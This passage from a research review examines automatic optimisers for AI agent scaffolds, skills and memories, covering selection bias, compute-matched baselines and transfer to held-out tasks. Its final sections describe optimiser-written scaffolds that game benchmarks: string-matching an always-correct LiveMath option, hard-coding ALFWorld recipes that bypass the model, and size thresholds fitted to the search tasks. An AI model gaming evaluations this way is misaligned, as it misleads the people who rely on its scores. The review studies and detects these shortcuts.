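Each broken task therefore counts twice. This is a less strict version of RELAI-VCL's no-regression rule, and both help catch edits that apply too widely. It also filters out some noise. Suppose an edit has no effect, and each of 20 validation tasks has a 20% chance of changing outcome, equally often in either direction. A rule that accepts any rise in the average would keep the edit about 40% of the time, while this one would keep it about 22%.

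GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks. It beat the best existing method by 4.3 points on HealthBench and by 22.5 on SWE-bench, where it solved 47.5% of the tasks. These leads are large even for such small test sets, but the comparison isn't equal, because at test time GSO makes an extra model call to write the skill, checks its own output, and may retry once. The other methods do none of this. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their result which part of the method produced the gain. Giving the agent without a skill the same check and retry would help, as would testing the original hand-written guide before any tuning.

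GSO's search scores are another reason for caution. On SpreadsheetBench, GSO gained 12.5 points on its search tasks and 32.5 on its test tasks. Its retention is between +12 and +20 points on five of the six benchmarks and −5.2 points on the sixth, HealthBench. Avoiding overfitting would explain a retention near zero, but not a much larger gain on tasks that weren't used in the search. The extra check and retry could explain the larger gain if the agent had them only during testing.

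### Tasks gained and tasks lost

Most optimisers report only the average score, which hides how many tasks an edit fixed and how many it broke. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted both. They ran three optimisers (GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam) on terminal tasks, customer service and business workflows, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna as executors. Every optimiser began with the same hand-written skill, which tells the agent to verify its work before saying it has finished. Sixteen of the skills the optimisers returned differed from this one.

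On their test tasks, each run three times, the sixteen skills scored an average of 0.1 points higher than the starting skill. The development tasks served as the validation set. On 12.5% of them, the ten skills that came from GEPA and SkillOpt succeeded where the starting skill had failed, and on 2.7% they failed where it had succeeded. On the test tasks the shares were 8.9% and 6.9%, so the net gain fell from almost 10 points to 2.

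Most of the 6.9% could be noise rather than damage from over-wide rules, since two test runs of the unchanged starting skill also differ on 1.9% to 7.8% of the tasks in each direction. The loop rejected candidates that did worse on the development tasks, which would explain the small share of losses there. To see how large a gain this selection could produce alone, Zhou and colleagues simulated each optimiser's acceptance rule with candidates identical to the starting skill. For the GEPA and SkillOpt runs with DeepSeek, between 56% and 94% of the simulations showed a gain at least as large as the one actually observed.

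The two skills tuned with GPT-6-Luna on business workflows are an exception. Each newly solved about 15% of the 120 test tasks, while one newly failed 7.5% and the other 4.2%, although their development scores had hardly changed. Over three test runs, their gains were 4.2 and 5.6 points. Even this result needs repeating, because two runs of the starting skill can differ by 5.8 points on these tasks.

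The rules in these skills clearly made the agent more cautious, an effect that isn't visible in success rates. In 59 edits made with DeepSeek, the proposers added 337 rules, and 58 of the edits made the skill longer. About half of the rules were instructions to check something again, and others were instructions to make one change at a time. On the business workflows, 56% of the agent's state-changing calls shared a turn with another such call under the starting skill, but at most 0.3% did under the learned skills, so the agent was evidently making one change at a time everywhere. Some of this caution is useful, since two changes made at once can overwrite each other. But each extra turn sends the whole conversation to the model again, and the sixteen skills made the agent read about 16% more input tokens per task than the starting skill did.

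### Sharpening and expanding

Zhou and colleagues also asked how skills improve an agent. They count a task as covered if the agent solves it in at least one of three test runs. A skill expands the agent if it lets the agent cover new tasks. It sharpens the agent if the agent more often solves tasks it could already solve sometimes, and approaches them more consistently.

Summed over the three optimisers, the learned skills covered 57 tasks that the starting skill did not and lost 62 that it did. Coverage over three runs is noisy, because an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will solve it at least once only about half the time. Gains and losses of similar size would therefore be likely even if nothing had changed. There was some sign of sharpening, since the agent's sequences of tool calls became more alike in 68% of tasks whose success rate rose, compared with 49% of tasks whose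 success rate stayed the same.

Sharpening can still help a lot when the starting scaffold is poor. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment starting from a three-word skill, "Solve the task." On the business workflows, SkillOpt raised test success from 25.0% to 43.3%, and GEPA raised it to 44.4%. In both cases, 16.7 points of the gain came from tasks that the agent could already solve at least once in three runs, either with no skill or with the hand-written one. Skills tuned from the hand-written start had about the same final scores. The same experiment produced no gain on the customer-service tasks.

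These results help explain why the two studies differ. Piao and colleagues measured gains over an agent with no skill, so a few sensible checks could add several points. Zhou and colleagues started from a skill that already contained such checks, and the optimisers found little else to add.

### Copied commands and abstract lessons

An agent with a memory also has to decide how much of each past run to keep. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares four formats that range from complete records to general advice. A trajectory contains every command the agent ran and its output. A workflow keeps only the commands that seem reusable. A summary describes in a paragraph what happened and why the run succeeded or failed. An insight has a title, a description and a short lesson, and the model that writes it must leave out specific files and details.

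They tested these formats on six coding benchmarks. For each benchmark, the agent could use only memories from the other five, and it read the three most similar ones before starting a task. Scores are pass@3 (at least one success in three runs). The task counts in the table are inferred from the published scores, which are consistent with a total of 491 tasks.

| Memory (GPT-5-mini) | Average pass@3 | Tasks solved |
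|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 257 |
| Trajectories | 53.4% | 262 |
| Workflows | 53.8% | 264 |
| Summaries | 54.6% | 268 |
| Insights | 56.0% | 275 |

Each increase in the abstraction of the memories improved the results, but the differences are small. If 20% of outcomes change between two conditions, the standard error is about 2 points, so the 3.7-point gain from insights is suggestive and the ranking of the four formats is less certain. Trajectories still did slightly better on average than no memory, but they solved fewer tasks on Terminal-Bench 2 (24 instead of 28) and on a set of machine-learning tasks (7 instead of 8).

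In one of the failures, the agent retrieved the trajectory of a run that predicted house prices. That run had passed an argument called "sparse" to a library function that didn't accept it. The trajectory included the resulting error message, but the agent followed the commands anyway and caused an error in its own run. The agent that read an insight from the same benchmark succeeded. The insight was to read the evaluation code first and adapt to changes in the library. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify how insights had helped, only 5.5% of the benefit came from algorithms, and most came from working habits such as inspecting files before editing them and testing the result.

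Trajectories are also far longer than insights, so the difference between the formats isn't only abstraction. To test abstraction separately from length, Kim and colleagues asked a model to guess the original task from each insight. They compared the 30% of insights that revealed the most about their original task with the 30% that revealed the least. The less revealing group scored higher on all three benchmarks, but by an average of only 1.1 points (53.4% compared with 52.3%), which is weak evidence that abstraction alone makes the difference.

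Abstract memories can mislead too. Kim and colleagues looked at tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it. In some cases, the agent took advice about verification as reassurance, relied on its own superficial checks and missed part of the specification. In others, it followed a familiar good practice when the new task required something else. On three of the benchmarks, rewriting the retrieved memories to suit the new task gave a lower average (60.8%) than using them unchanged (63.0%).

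### From 16 tasks to 86

Memories can carry over much better when the tasks share tools and policies. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 114 customer-service tasks for an online shop from τ²-bench. The proposer learned from the agent's failures on 16 tasks, and the loop screened changes on another 12. The agent then attempted each of the remaining 86, the test set, four times.

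Yu and colleagues' system, Recuris, stores skills and keeps a list of the goals in the current task. A goal counts as done only when a tool's response confirms it. The proposer can edit the skills, the format of the list, the checks on it and the rules for when a skill appears. With the starting memory, which contained no skills, the agent solved 54.1% of the test tasks. Yu and colleagues tested nine versions of the memory from three separate tuning runs. Eight of them raised the score by 9.0 to 17.4 points, with confidence intervals above zero, and the median gain was 10.6. The agent never called up the ninth version on a test task, and that version's gain was not clearly different from zero.

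The 17-point gain is the highest of nine results on the same test tasks, so chance probably inflated it a little. The later version from the same run gained 9.3 points. Two runs of the identical starting memory had the same average, with a confidence interval of about ±7 points. A safer estimate of the gain is around 10 points.

Sixteen tasks may have been enough because one failure was so common. Without Recuris, the agent made no change in 42% of the attempts that required a change to the database, often after the customer had agreed to it. With Recuris, the share was 16%. Two proposers built on different software responded to the 16 tasks with similar repairs, which recorded whether a request was authorised and added a check before the agent acted.

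In two other settings, learning across tasks did not help. On airline tasks, two tuned memories produced no clear gain on their held-out sets of 25 and 29 tasks. The agent already solved 73% and 81% of the tasks in those sets, and it retrieved the memory on only about half of them. Yu and colleagues explain that most of the failures worth fixing were already in the search and validation sets. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where tasks have little in common, the loop ran thirteen times and accepted no changes.

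Yu and colleagues also tested how much it matters when the agent sees a skill. They ran two versions of the agent on all 114 shop tasks, using the same ten skills with identical wording. In the first version, the skills for using tools were always in context and the model decided when to apply them. In the second, the scaffold showed the model the skill for a tool only after the model drafted a call to that tool that would change the database. The first version solved 65.6% of the tasks and the second solved 83.6%. An agent with the list of goals but no skills solved 82.0%.

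The skills added almost nothing when they appeared at the right moment, and lowered the score by about 16 points when they were always there. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of applying a rule too widely, because the text of the skills is the same in both versions. However, the version that shows skills at the right moment also holds back the drafted call and makes the model write it again, which could account for some of the 18-point difference.

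### Whether abstraction explains the results

Kim and colleagues conclude that a memory's level of abstraction determines whether it carries over to new tasks. The house-price commands that failed in their work and the fixed column names that Piao and colleagues found both fit this explanation. Memories that leave out specific details are safer because those details often don't hold in a new task.

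SkillOpt's round-9 edit, "Always create a summary file", is more general than "create one when required", but it seems to have been worse. Making a lesson more general can remove details of the old task, but it can also remove the conditions under which the lesson is true.

Specific knowledge, however, carries over when the thing it describes comes up again. The skills in the shop memory concern particular tools, such as the one for exchanging delivered items. They would be useless to an agent outside the shop, but they carry over to the test tasks because those tasks use the same tools.

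*Daedalus*, by Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), provides further counterexamples by comparing several memories that all consist of written lessons. ReasoningBank is especially relevant because Kim and colleagues modelled their insight format on it. The table gives average success rates over five runs, with one memory built for each method on each benchmark.

| Memory | AppWorld (168 test tasks) | τ²-bench shop (40) | AutomationBench (70) |
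|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 57.5% | 31.7% |
| ReasoningBank | 48.0% | 64.0% | 19.1% |
| ACE | 60.5% | 70.5% | 26.3% |
| AutoGuide | 44.0% | 61.5% | 35.4% |
| ExpeL | 59.0% | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Daedalus, same training tasks | 60.8% | 70.0% | 40.0% |

On AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 12.6 points and ACE lowered it by 5.4, while the insights from ExpeL raised it by 10.9. All three store general advice in plain language, so abstraction can't explain the gap of more than 20 points between the best and worst. The standard errors on this benchmark are about 3 points or less, but they cover only noise between runs. A second memory built with the same method might have scored differently.

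Edy and colleagues suggest that testing determines whether a lesson helps. In Daedalus, after the agent fails a task, another model writes a lesson from the failure. The lesson enters memory only after the agent succeeds three times in a row with it in context. These lessons helped on all three benchmarks. But testing can't be the whole explanation, because ExpeL had the highest score on AutomationBench, and it draws its insights from comparing successful and failed attempts without testing them this way. Repeated success on the task that produced a lesson also doesn't show whether the lesson will make the agent fail at other tasks.

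Showing each lesson only where it applies does not always help much, although it would explain the result with the ten shop skills. AutoGuide, which attaches a condition to each guideline, made no difference on AppWorld and gained only about 4 points on each of the other two benchmarks. Edy and colleagues found that their agent did better with all its lessons in context from the start than with a few retrieved at each turn, which seems to contradict the shop experiment. This may be because Daedalus tests each lesson in context from the start of a task and merges overlapping lessons before using them.

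The results fit best with the explanation that a lesson helps on new tasks only if the problem it solves comes up again and the lesson doesn't change what the agent does elsewhere. The shop memory met the first requirement on the shop's own test tasks but hardly at all on the airline tasks, and the round-9 edit failed the second. Making a lesson more abstract can help it meet the first requirement but make it more likely to fail the second. However, this explanation was formed after the results were known, and only the experiment with the ten shop skills deliberately varied when a lesson applied while keeping its text fixed. ReasoningBank's loss on AutomationBench would be a good test of the explanation. Edy and colleagues have released their agents' trajectories, so other researchers could check whether, on the tasks it lost, the agent was following a lesson that didn't apply.

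## Extra attempts mistaken for a better scaffold

A proposer that can edit the workflow or control code can raise the score without learning anything about the tasks, by making the agent try more often. Suppose the workbook agent answers each question five times and returns a figure only if at least three runs agree on it. If each run is right with probability 0.6 on every question, this vote is right 68% of the time. Retrying after a failed check, using a second model call to criticise the first answer, or raising the step limit can also raise the score.

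None of these changes refers to a search task, so the workbook agent gains 8 points on the search set and keeps all 8 on the test set. An overfit scaffold would lose some of that gain. But the company now pays for five runs on every question, and it could have gained the same 8 points without any tuning. If a developer credits the gain to a better design, the claim is as inflated as an overfit score, and a held-out test won't reveal it.

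### Giving the starting scaffold the same budget

The remedy is a compute-matched baseline, which is the starting scaffold with as much computation per task as the tuned one uses. Ding and colleagues write it as $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ and measure the effect of computation alone as

$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0).$$

If the tuned scaffold calls the model ten times as often, the starting scaffold runs ten times on each task and a rule combines the results. If the tuned scaffold uses no extra computation, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is $H_0$ and $T$ is zero. Suppose a tuned workbook agent scores 72% with five runs per question, 12 points more than a single run of the starting scaffold. A vote over five runs of the starting scaffold already gains 8 of those points, so something in the design has to explain only the other 4.

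In the 21 settings where Ding and colleagues found a significant search gain, $T$ accounted for an average of 14% of the gain. $T$ was zero in every setting that used the SkillOpt optimiser, which edits a document and does not change the control flow.

To compare scaffolds at equal computation, evaluators must decide what to count. *TTHE* (2026) describes a tuned scaffold for bug fixing that tells the agent to reproduce the bug first and allows it more steps. Both the tuned and original scaffolds make one attempt per task, so evaluators who match only the number of attempts would attribute any gain from the extra steps to the new workflow. Matching tokens or model calls would be fairer.

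The rule for combining runs matters even more. Ding and colleagues allow a majority vote, pass@10 or another rule that suits the task, and have a person approve the choice. With five runs of the workbook agent, a majority vote scores 68%. Pass@5 scores 99%, which almost no tuned scaffold could beat with a single answer, but it needs an answer key to identify a correct run.

### Searches that rediscover voting

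In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the workflows that automatic searches return. They compared six systems that build teams of model calls, including AFlow and ADAS, with a majority vote over five answers sampled from one model.

AFlow produced 14 final workflows across five benchmarks and three models. Seven of them run one prompt three times and combine the answers. This is a modest result for 20 rounds of a tree search that can build far more elaborate structures. Four of the seven did worse than the five-answer baseline, though they also had two fewer votes.

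In ADAS, validation accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, often peaked early in the search and then fell or levelled off. Jwalapuram and colleagues call the good candidates "lucky" iterations. The validation set had only 32 questions, so at an accuracy near 82% each score has a standard error of almost 7 points, and luck could easily decide which candidate scored highest. When the researchers sorted ADAS's designs by their components, the main sign of improvement came from designs that sample several answers and compare them. On GPQA-Diamond these averaged 82.2%, 1.3 points above the average of all designs. Jwalapuram and colleagues also report, from correspondence with the developers of ADAS, that the original results came from scoring every candidate on the test set and taking the highest. If so, the published test scores also suffer from selection bias.

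The table gives the results with GPT-5.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | One answer | Vote over five | AFlow | ADAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 166 | 87.1% | 87.3% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| HLE-Maths (advanced mathematics) | 168 | 29.9% | 33.9% | 32.7% | 34.6% |
| SWE-bench Lite (bug fixing) | 168 | 43.9% | 57.1% | 39.1% | 27.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 268 | 83.3% | 83.9% | 75.8% | 67.6% |
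| SMFR (stock-trading puzzles) | 588 | 48.5% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 20.2% |

ADAS beat the vote once, by less than a point, and AFlow never did. The comparison favours the baseline a little, because each baseline figure is the best of several measurements. The ADAS search was also cut from 30 rounds to between 5 and 15 to save money, on every benchmark except GPQA-Diamond. Neither problem is likely to explain losses of 16 to 37 points.

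The cost comparison is less convincing. On GPQA-Diamond the vote cost $46, AFlow $275 and ADAS $832, but these figures include the search, which a company would pay for only once.

Workflow design can still matter a great deal. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote a workflow by hand for SMFR, where the task is to find which of several investors reached a profit target first. Separate model calls extract each investor's trades and work out the prices needed, and Python code compares the results. With GPT-5, the workflow scored 96.5%, almost 40 points above the vote, and cost only 16% more to run. With GPT-4o, it gained nothing because the model kept making mistakes in retrieval and arithmetic.

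### Five runs per task, spent four ways

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, from July 2026, applies the same test to whole scaffolds. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark that earlier studies had used for tuning. The starting scaffold gave the model a single tool for running shell commands. Each method had a budget of five runs per task:

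- Parallel sampling runs the starting scaffold five times independently and picks one result.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the scaffold fixed, but each new run can read a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution tunes one scaffold for all the tasks, using the optimiser Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE).
- Harness scaling rewrites the scaffold separately for each task after every run.

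Wang and colleagues tried all four methods with and without the benchmark's unit tests, the programs that check whether a task is complete. Without the tests, the model chooses among its own five results in parallel sampling, and the other methods use their latest version. With the tests, every method is given the results showing which runs passed, and parallel sampling returns a passing run if there is one. The table shows averages over the three models, with each experiment repeated twice.

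| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests, pass@1 | With unit tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one run | 68.2% | 67.6% | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without unit tests, parallel sampling raised every model's score by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Harness evolution raised two models' scores slightly but lowered GPT-5.4's by 5.6 points, so the average score with harness evolution was lower than with the untouched scaffold.

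In the pass@1 column with unit tests, the 12-point gap between parallel sampling (82.0%) and harness evolution (69.7%) exaggerates the difference. Parallel sampling has the same score in both columns because its result is already the best of five runs, as picked by the tests. Tuning still added little. Harness evolution raised the success rate of a single run from 67.6% under the starting scaffold to 69.7%, but it solved fewer tasks in five runs than parallel sampling did, 79.0% compared with 82.0%.

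Harness evolution still trailed with ten runs instead of five, a setting tested only on Claude Opus 4.6. When unit tests were available, rewriting the scaffold for each task solved 94.4% of tasks at least once, slightly more than the 93.1% for sequential refinement. Wang and colleagues attribute that difference to noise.

They then tested whether a tuned scaffold helps on new tasks, using 45 of the benchmark's tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing a scaffold and 34 for testing. The average test score was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With two runs on each of the 34 test tasks, changes of that size amount to a different result in about one run.

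### Whether the conclusion follows

Wang and colleagues conclude that harness evolution's gains on Terminal-Bench come largely from making several attempts, and that its changes don't generalise. The argument runs as follows:

1. A fair comparison gives every method the same number of runs and the same feedback.
2. A better scaffold would succeed more often in a single run.
3. On Terminal-Bench, tuning hardly raised the single-run score, and repeated attempts under the starting scaffold raised the final score more.
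4. On held-out tasks, the tuned scaffolds did no better than the starting one.

One objection to the equal-budget comparison is that parallel sampling with unit tests needs those tests whenever the agent is working, while an optimiser needs them only during tuning. A programmer fixing a bug may have tests, but nobody at the company has one for the Lyon travel total. This is a good reason to disregard the 82.0%, but not the 72.3%, which the model achieved by choosing among its own results.

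A developer can also reuse a scaffold after tuning it once. Five rounds on 55 tuning and validation tasks take 275 runs, while making five attempts instead of one takes four extra runs on every new task, so tuning would require fewer runs overall after about 70 new tasks. Wang and colleagues leave scaffold editing out of their budget, and including it would raise that number slightly. But the saving matters only if the tuned scaffold does better on new tasks, and here it didn't. Wang and colleagues left the other three methods out of this experiment because they produce nothing reusable. But a company choosing between one run of a tuned scaffold and five runs of an untuned one would need to know how parallel sampling without unit tests performs on the same 34 tasks.

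The held-out result is also too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. If noise alone changes 20% of outcomes between two single runs, the average over three models has a standard error of about 3 points. The true effect could be a gain or a loss of as much as 6 points.

Wang and colleagues go further and call the result a sign of severe overfitting to the training tasks. The evidence for this is weak. They report only test scores for the split, so retention can't be calculated. Harness evolution also gained only 2.1 points in a single run when tuned on all 89 tasks, which suggests it had little gain to lose on new ones. The edits don't clearly support the diagnosis either. For the shared scaffold, they describe general changes, such as a reminder to produce output before time runs out and a check that stops the agent from finishing without the required files. The narrow edits they print, such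 as the exact version of a compiler dependency for one task, come from harness scaling, where edits don't need to work on other tasks because each scaffold serves only one. The held-out experiment shows a failure to improve more clearly than it shows overfitting.

### Whether the benchmark or the optimiser is to blame

Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench may leave little for a scaffold to improve, because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks the models can solve. They found a set of hard tasks that no edit affected, and many edits only saved time on tasks the models could already solve.

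Two other studies suggest that scaffolds usually fix mistakes in execution. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that between 4% and 7% of runs ended in an error under its starting scaffold and about 2% or fewer after tuning, while wrong answers mostly did not become less common. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) attributes much of its gains to rules that prevent mistakes in execution, and finds held-out gains of about zero on Python tasks with all three of its models. If the executor seldom makes such mistakes on a benchmark, even the best scaffold will hardly change the score.

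Results from *Dream-RSI* (2026) seem to contradict this, but they come from the tasks that guided the search. On the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, its search raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 72.5% to 80.9%, and a Meta-Harness search reached 79%. These are the scores of winning candidates, so selection bias and task-specific fixes could explain some or all of the rise. The results therefore don't show that a scaffold can gain 8 points on new tasks of this kind.

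The result also applies to a reduced version of one optimiser, AHE, with a single run per task in each round, rather than to scaffold tuning in general. AHE normally includes an agent that looks for existing scaffolds outside the benchmark. Wang and colleagues switched this agent off because it could import solutions already fitted to Terminal-Bench, which was sensible for their purpose.

Other methods besides AHE also show weak transfer, however. *TransHarness* (2026) started several optimisers from the same coding agent and tested their scaffolds on another benchmark, DeepSWE. Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on its search tasks but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE, where two other optimisers gained 0.3 points each. The paper's own method gained 3.2, with seven changes that had passed a review. A separately built scaffold with fourteen unreviewed changes scored 67.3%, about 6 points below the starting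 agent, so the review may matter more than the amount of tuning.

By contrast, *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of legal agents, varied the computation available to a fixed scaffold and attributed most of its improvement to the procedures the scaffold retained rather than to extra computation. In its tuning experiment on ten hard tasks, accuracy with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 45.3% to 55.8%. But the loop kept the best score so far, which can never fall and tends to rise through noise alone. A held-out test with equal computation would be much better evidence.

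### What extra attempts cannot do

Running the starting scaffold many more times can also show whether tuning has made new tasks solvable. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran starting scaffolds and scaffolds from Meta-Harness up to 128 times on each test task.

On LawBench, where the model must name the criminal charges in a case, tuning the scaffold raised a small open model's single-run score by 25.1 points. Over 64 runs, the starting scaffold solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once and the tuned one solved 56, a difference of only 3 points. Most of the single-run gain came from more reliably solving tasks that the agent could already solve sometimes.

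That gain matters even if repeated attempts could solve the same tasks. A user who can't tell which of 64 answers is correct benefits from a 25-point rise in first-answer accuracy, but not from a task solved once in 64 runs. By Wang and colleagues' standard of single-run success, the scaffold is better on held-out tasks, at least those from the same source.

On one question from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two articles, tuning the scaffold achieved what extra attempts did not. The question was who produced the film *Blow Out*. The starting scaffold used its second search to repeat the question, and in 128 runs it never found the article on the producer, George Litto. The tuned scaffold used its second search to look up a name it had found in the first. It found the article in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. Both scaffolds had the same limits on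 model calls, searches and passages.

Such cases were too rare to change the results on hard questions. The starting scaffold solved 70.7% of those questions at least once in 128 runs, and two tuned scaffolds solved between 70.7% and 73.2%. Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, solved 78.0% with the starting scaffold.

### Rewriting the scaffold for a single game

Wang and colleagues also looked for tasks where changing the scaffold would help more than trying again. They chose games, which are hard for current models and provide frequent feedback. In the games, they compared only sequential refinement and harness scaling, so each scaffold had to work in just one game.

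ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games whose rules the player has to discover. The score for each level depends on the squared ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. The fixed scaffold was a version of VISTA, a system built for these games, with its written memory switched off. Harness scaling could restore the memory and let the agent write its own skills, tools and automatic rules as it played. Every run had at most 2,000 actions.

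| Scaffold on 25 public games | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no written memory | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Agent may edit its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent may edit memory, skills, tools and rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Full editing beat the fixed scaffold in 19 of the 25 games with Claude and in 18 with GPT-5.6 Terra, so the largest gains didn't come from one or two lucky games. In one game, Terra had to match small symbols but misread them on the screen. With only a memory to edit, it filled its notes with failed combinations and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one that compared symbols pixel by pixel, allowing for rotation and reflection, and won the game in 256 actions.

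The comparison matches game actions but not computation. Running a tool doesn't count as an action, and the agents ran their own tools 132 times per game with Claude and 197 times with Terra. Some of the gain may therefore come from more work between moves. That gain is real under the game's scoring, but the comparison is not the compute-matched one that Wang and colleagues ask for elsewhere.

Their other experiment controls better for this. In five tasks from EdgeBench, the agent has 12 hours to write and improve a program that plays a game, such as the dungeon game NetHack. Time spent editing the scaffold counts towards the limit. Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. It scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons. The advantage is less certain than on ARC-AGI-3 because there were only five games and two runs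 each.

These results don't conflict with the flat score on the 34 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, because the aim is different. In a game, the agent is meant to use that game's feedback to play it better, and the feedback is still available when the agent is in use. A tool that compares the symbols of one puzzle is a success even if no other game has symbols, though it would be a task-specific detail in a scaffold meant for all games. Wang and colleagues did not test a scaffold from one game on another, so the scores show how well an agent can adapt during a task, and retention doesn't apply to them.

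Rewriting the scaffold for each task helped much more here than on Terminal-Bench, and the reason is less clear. Wang and colleagues point to the games' difficulty, their unfamiliar rules and the detailed feedback. The starting scaffolds may also explain part of the difference. On Terminal-Bench the agent has a shell from the beginning and can write any script it needs during a run, but in the symbol game it had no way to examine the pixels with a program until it could add its own tools. Giving the fixed VISTA scaffold a general tool for running Python would show how much of the 34-point gain with Claude depends on editing the scaffold.

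## Shortcuts that work on every task in a benchmark

A held-out test exposes a rule only if the rule fails on the held-out tasks. Suppose one employee wrote all 80 of the company's questions and took every figure from the first sheet of a workbook. The proposer finds this pattern in the traces and adds "look only at the first sheet" to the prompt. The rule will fail when a colleague asks about the third sheet, but it raises the workbook agent's score by the same amount on the search set and the test set. Retention (the held-out gain minus the search gain) is therefore zero and gives no sign of overfitting. More test questions by the same author would not help, because they would also use only the first sheet.

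Such a rule is a benchmark-wide shortcut because it exploits a pattern across the whole benchmark, unlike a note about row 48 of the Lyon workbook, which relies on a detail of one task.

### An answer that was always right

LiveMath is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on research-level mathematics. Some questions include an option stating that one of the other options is correct but a stronger result can be proven. Ding and colleagues found this option in 21 of the 35 search questions, and it is the right answer in all 21. It also appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is right in all 53.

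They tuned scaffolds on LiveMath with three optimisers, and all three produced scaffolds that used the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that searches for the option's wording and returns its letter before calling the model. SkillOpt made the option the default choice in its skill, and Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) added a rule about it to the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 was the proposer each time, so the three results are not fully independent. But a skill printed in a separate study, *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026), also describes the option as the usual correct choice.

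With the Meta-Harness scaffold, the very small model Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered all 53 test questions that contain the option, but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall test score of 60% therefore mostly measures how often the option appears.

The option appears in 60% of the search questions and 43% of the test questions. If the starting scaffold does equally well on such questions in both sets, the shortcut alone gains about 71% as much on the test set as on the search set, which makes retention slightly negative. A developer relying on retention would conclude that the scaffold had overfitted a little and had otherwise become better at mathematics, although the whole gain came from one recurring phrase.

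### A program that plays without the model

ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does chores in a simulated house, such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. Ding and colleagues used the stricter kind of split, which holds out whole groups of tasks. They gave the optimisers 50 games with three of the six types of chore, set in kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. Only 25 of the 120 test games were new games of the same types. Another 20 took place in bedrooms, and 75 came from the other three types of chore.

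For Qwen3.5-0.8B, Meta-Harness expanded the scaffold from 66 lines of code to 503 and raised success on the search games from 0% to 100%. The expanded scaffold never calls the model. It matches the chore's description against fixed sentence patterns, looks up the likely places for each of 47 objects, and follows a recipe that uses the fridge for cooling, the microwave for heating and the sink for cleaning. It won 112 of the 120 test games (93.3%).

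The program has a recipe for cooling, although no search game required the agent to cool anything. Some validation games did, but the proposer received only the average validation score. Ding and colleagues suggest that the proposer already had knowledge of ALFWorld, a well-known benchmark, and wrote it into the code. This knowledge enters the scaffold only through tuning, so it counts as gain, whereas an executor's knowledge of the benchmark from training cancels out. It can also cover test tasks unlike any in the search set.

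### Dividing a gain into three parts

To detect such cases, Ding and colleagues developed Harness-Delta Attribution (HDA), which divides a search gain into overfitting, test-time scaling and a remainder. It needs two scaffolds besides the starting scaffold $H_0$ and the tuned scaffold $H$. One is the compute-matched baseline $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ from the previous section, which runs the starting scaffold with as much computation as the tuned one. The other is $H^{\text{neutral}}$, a copy of the tuned scaffold with its shortcuts switched off. The three parts are

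$$O = S(H) - S(H^{\text{neutral}}),$$

$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0),$$

$$G = S(H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}}),$$

and they add up to the search gain $S(H) - S(H_0)$.

The workbook agent from the previous section scored 60% before tuning and 72% after. A vote over five runs of the starting scaffold scored 68%. Suppose removing the rule about the first sheet lowers the tuned score from 72% to 69%. Then overfitting accounts for 3 of the 12 points gained and test-time scaling for 8, which leaves 1 point.

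An agent does most of the analysis. It first tests whether the search gain is statistically significant, and if the gain could be noise, it doesn't attribute it to anything. Otherwise it reads the scaffold's code, prompts and any available traces, looking for two kinds of shortcut. Direct shortcuts replace the model's work, for example with a constant answer, a lookup table or a string match. Benchmark-derived heuristics leave the work to the model but steer it with facts about how the benchmark was built. For each shortcut, the agent makes the smallest change that disables it. A person reviews the disabled parts and how the agent matched the computation.

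A scaffold for fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified tells the model when an edit command has changed no files, which helps in any repository. It also warns the model that its patch is too large once it adds 12 lines or deletes 8. These thresholds came from the search tasks, where successful patches were usually small, and they could discourage the model from writing a larger patch when another bug needs one. Disabling only the size warning removed 23% of the scaffold's gain.

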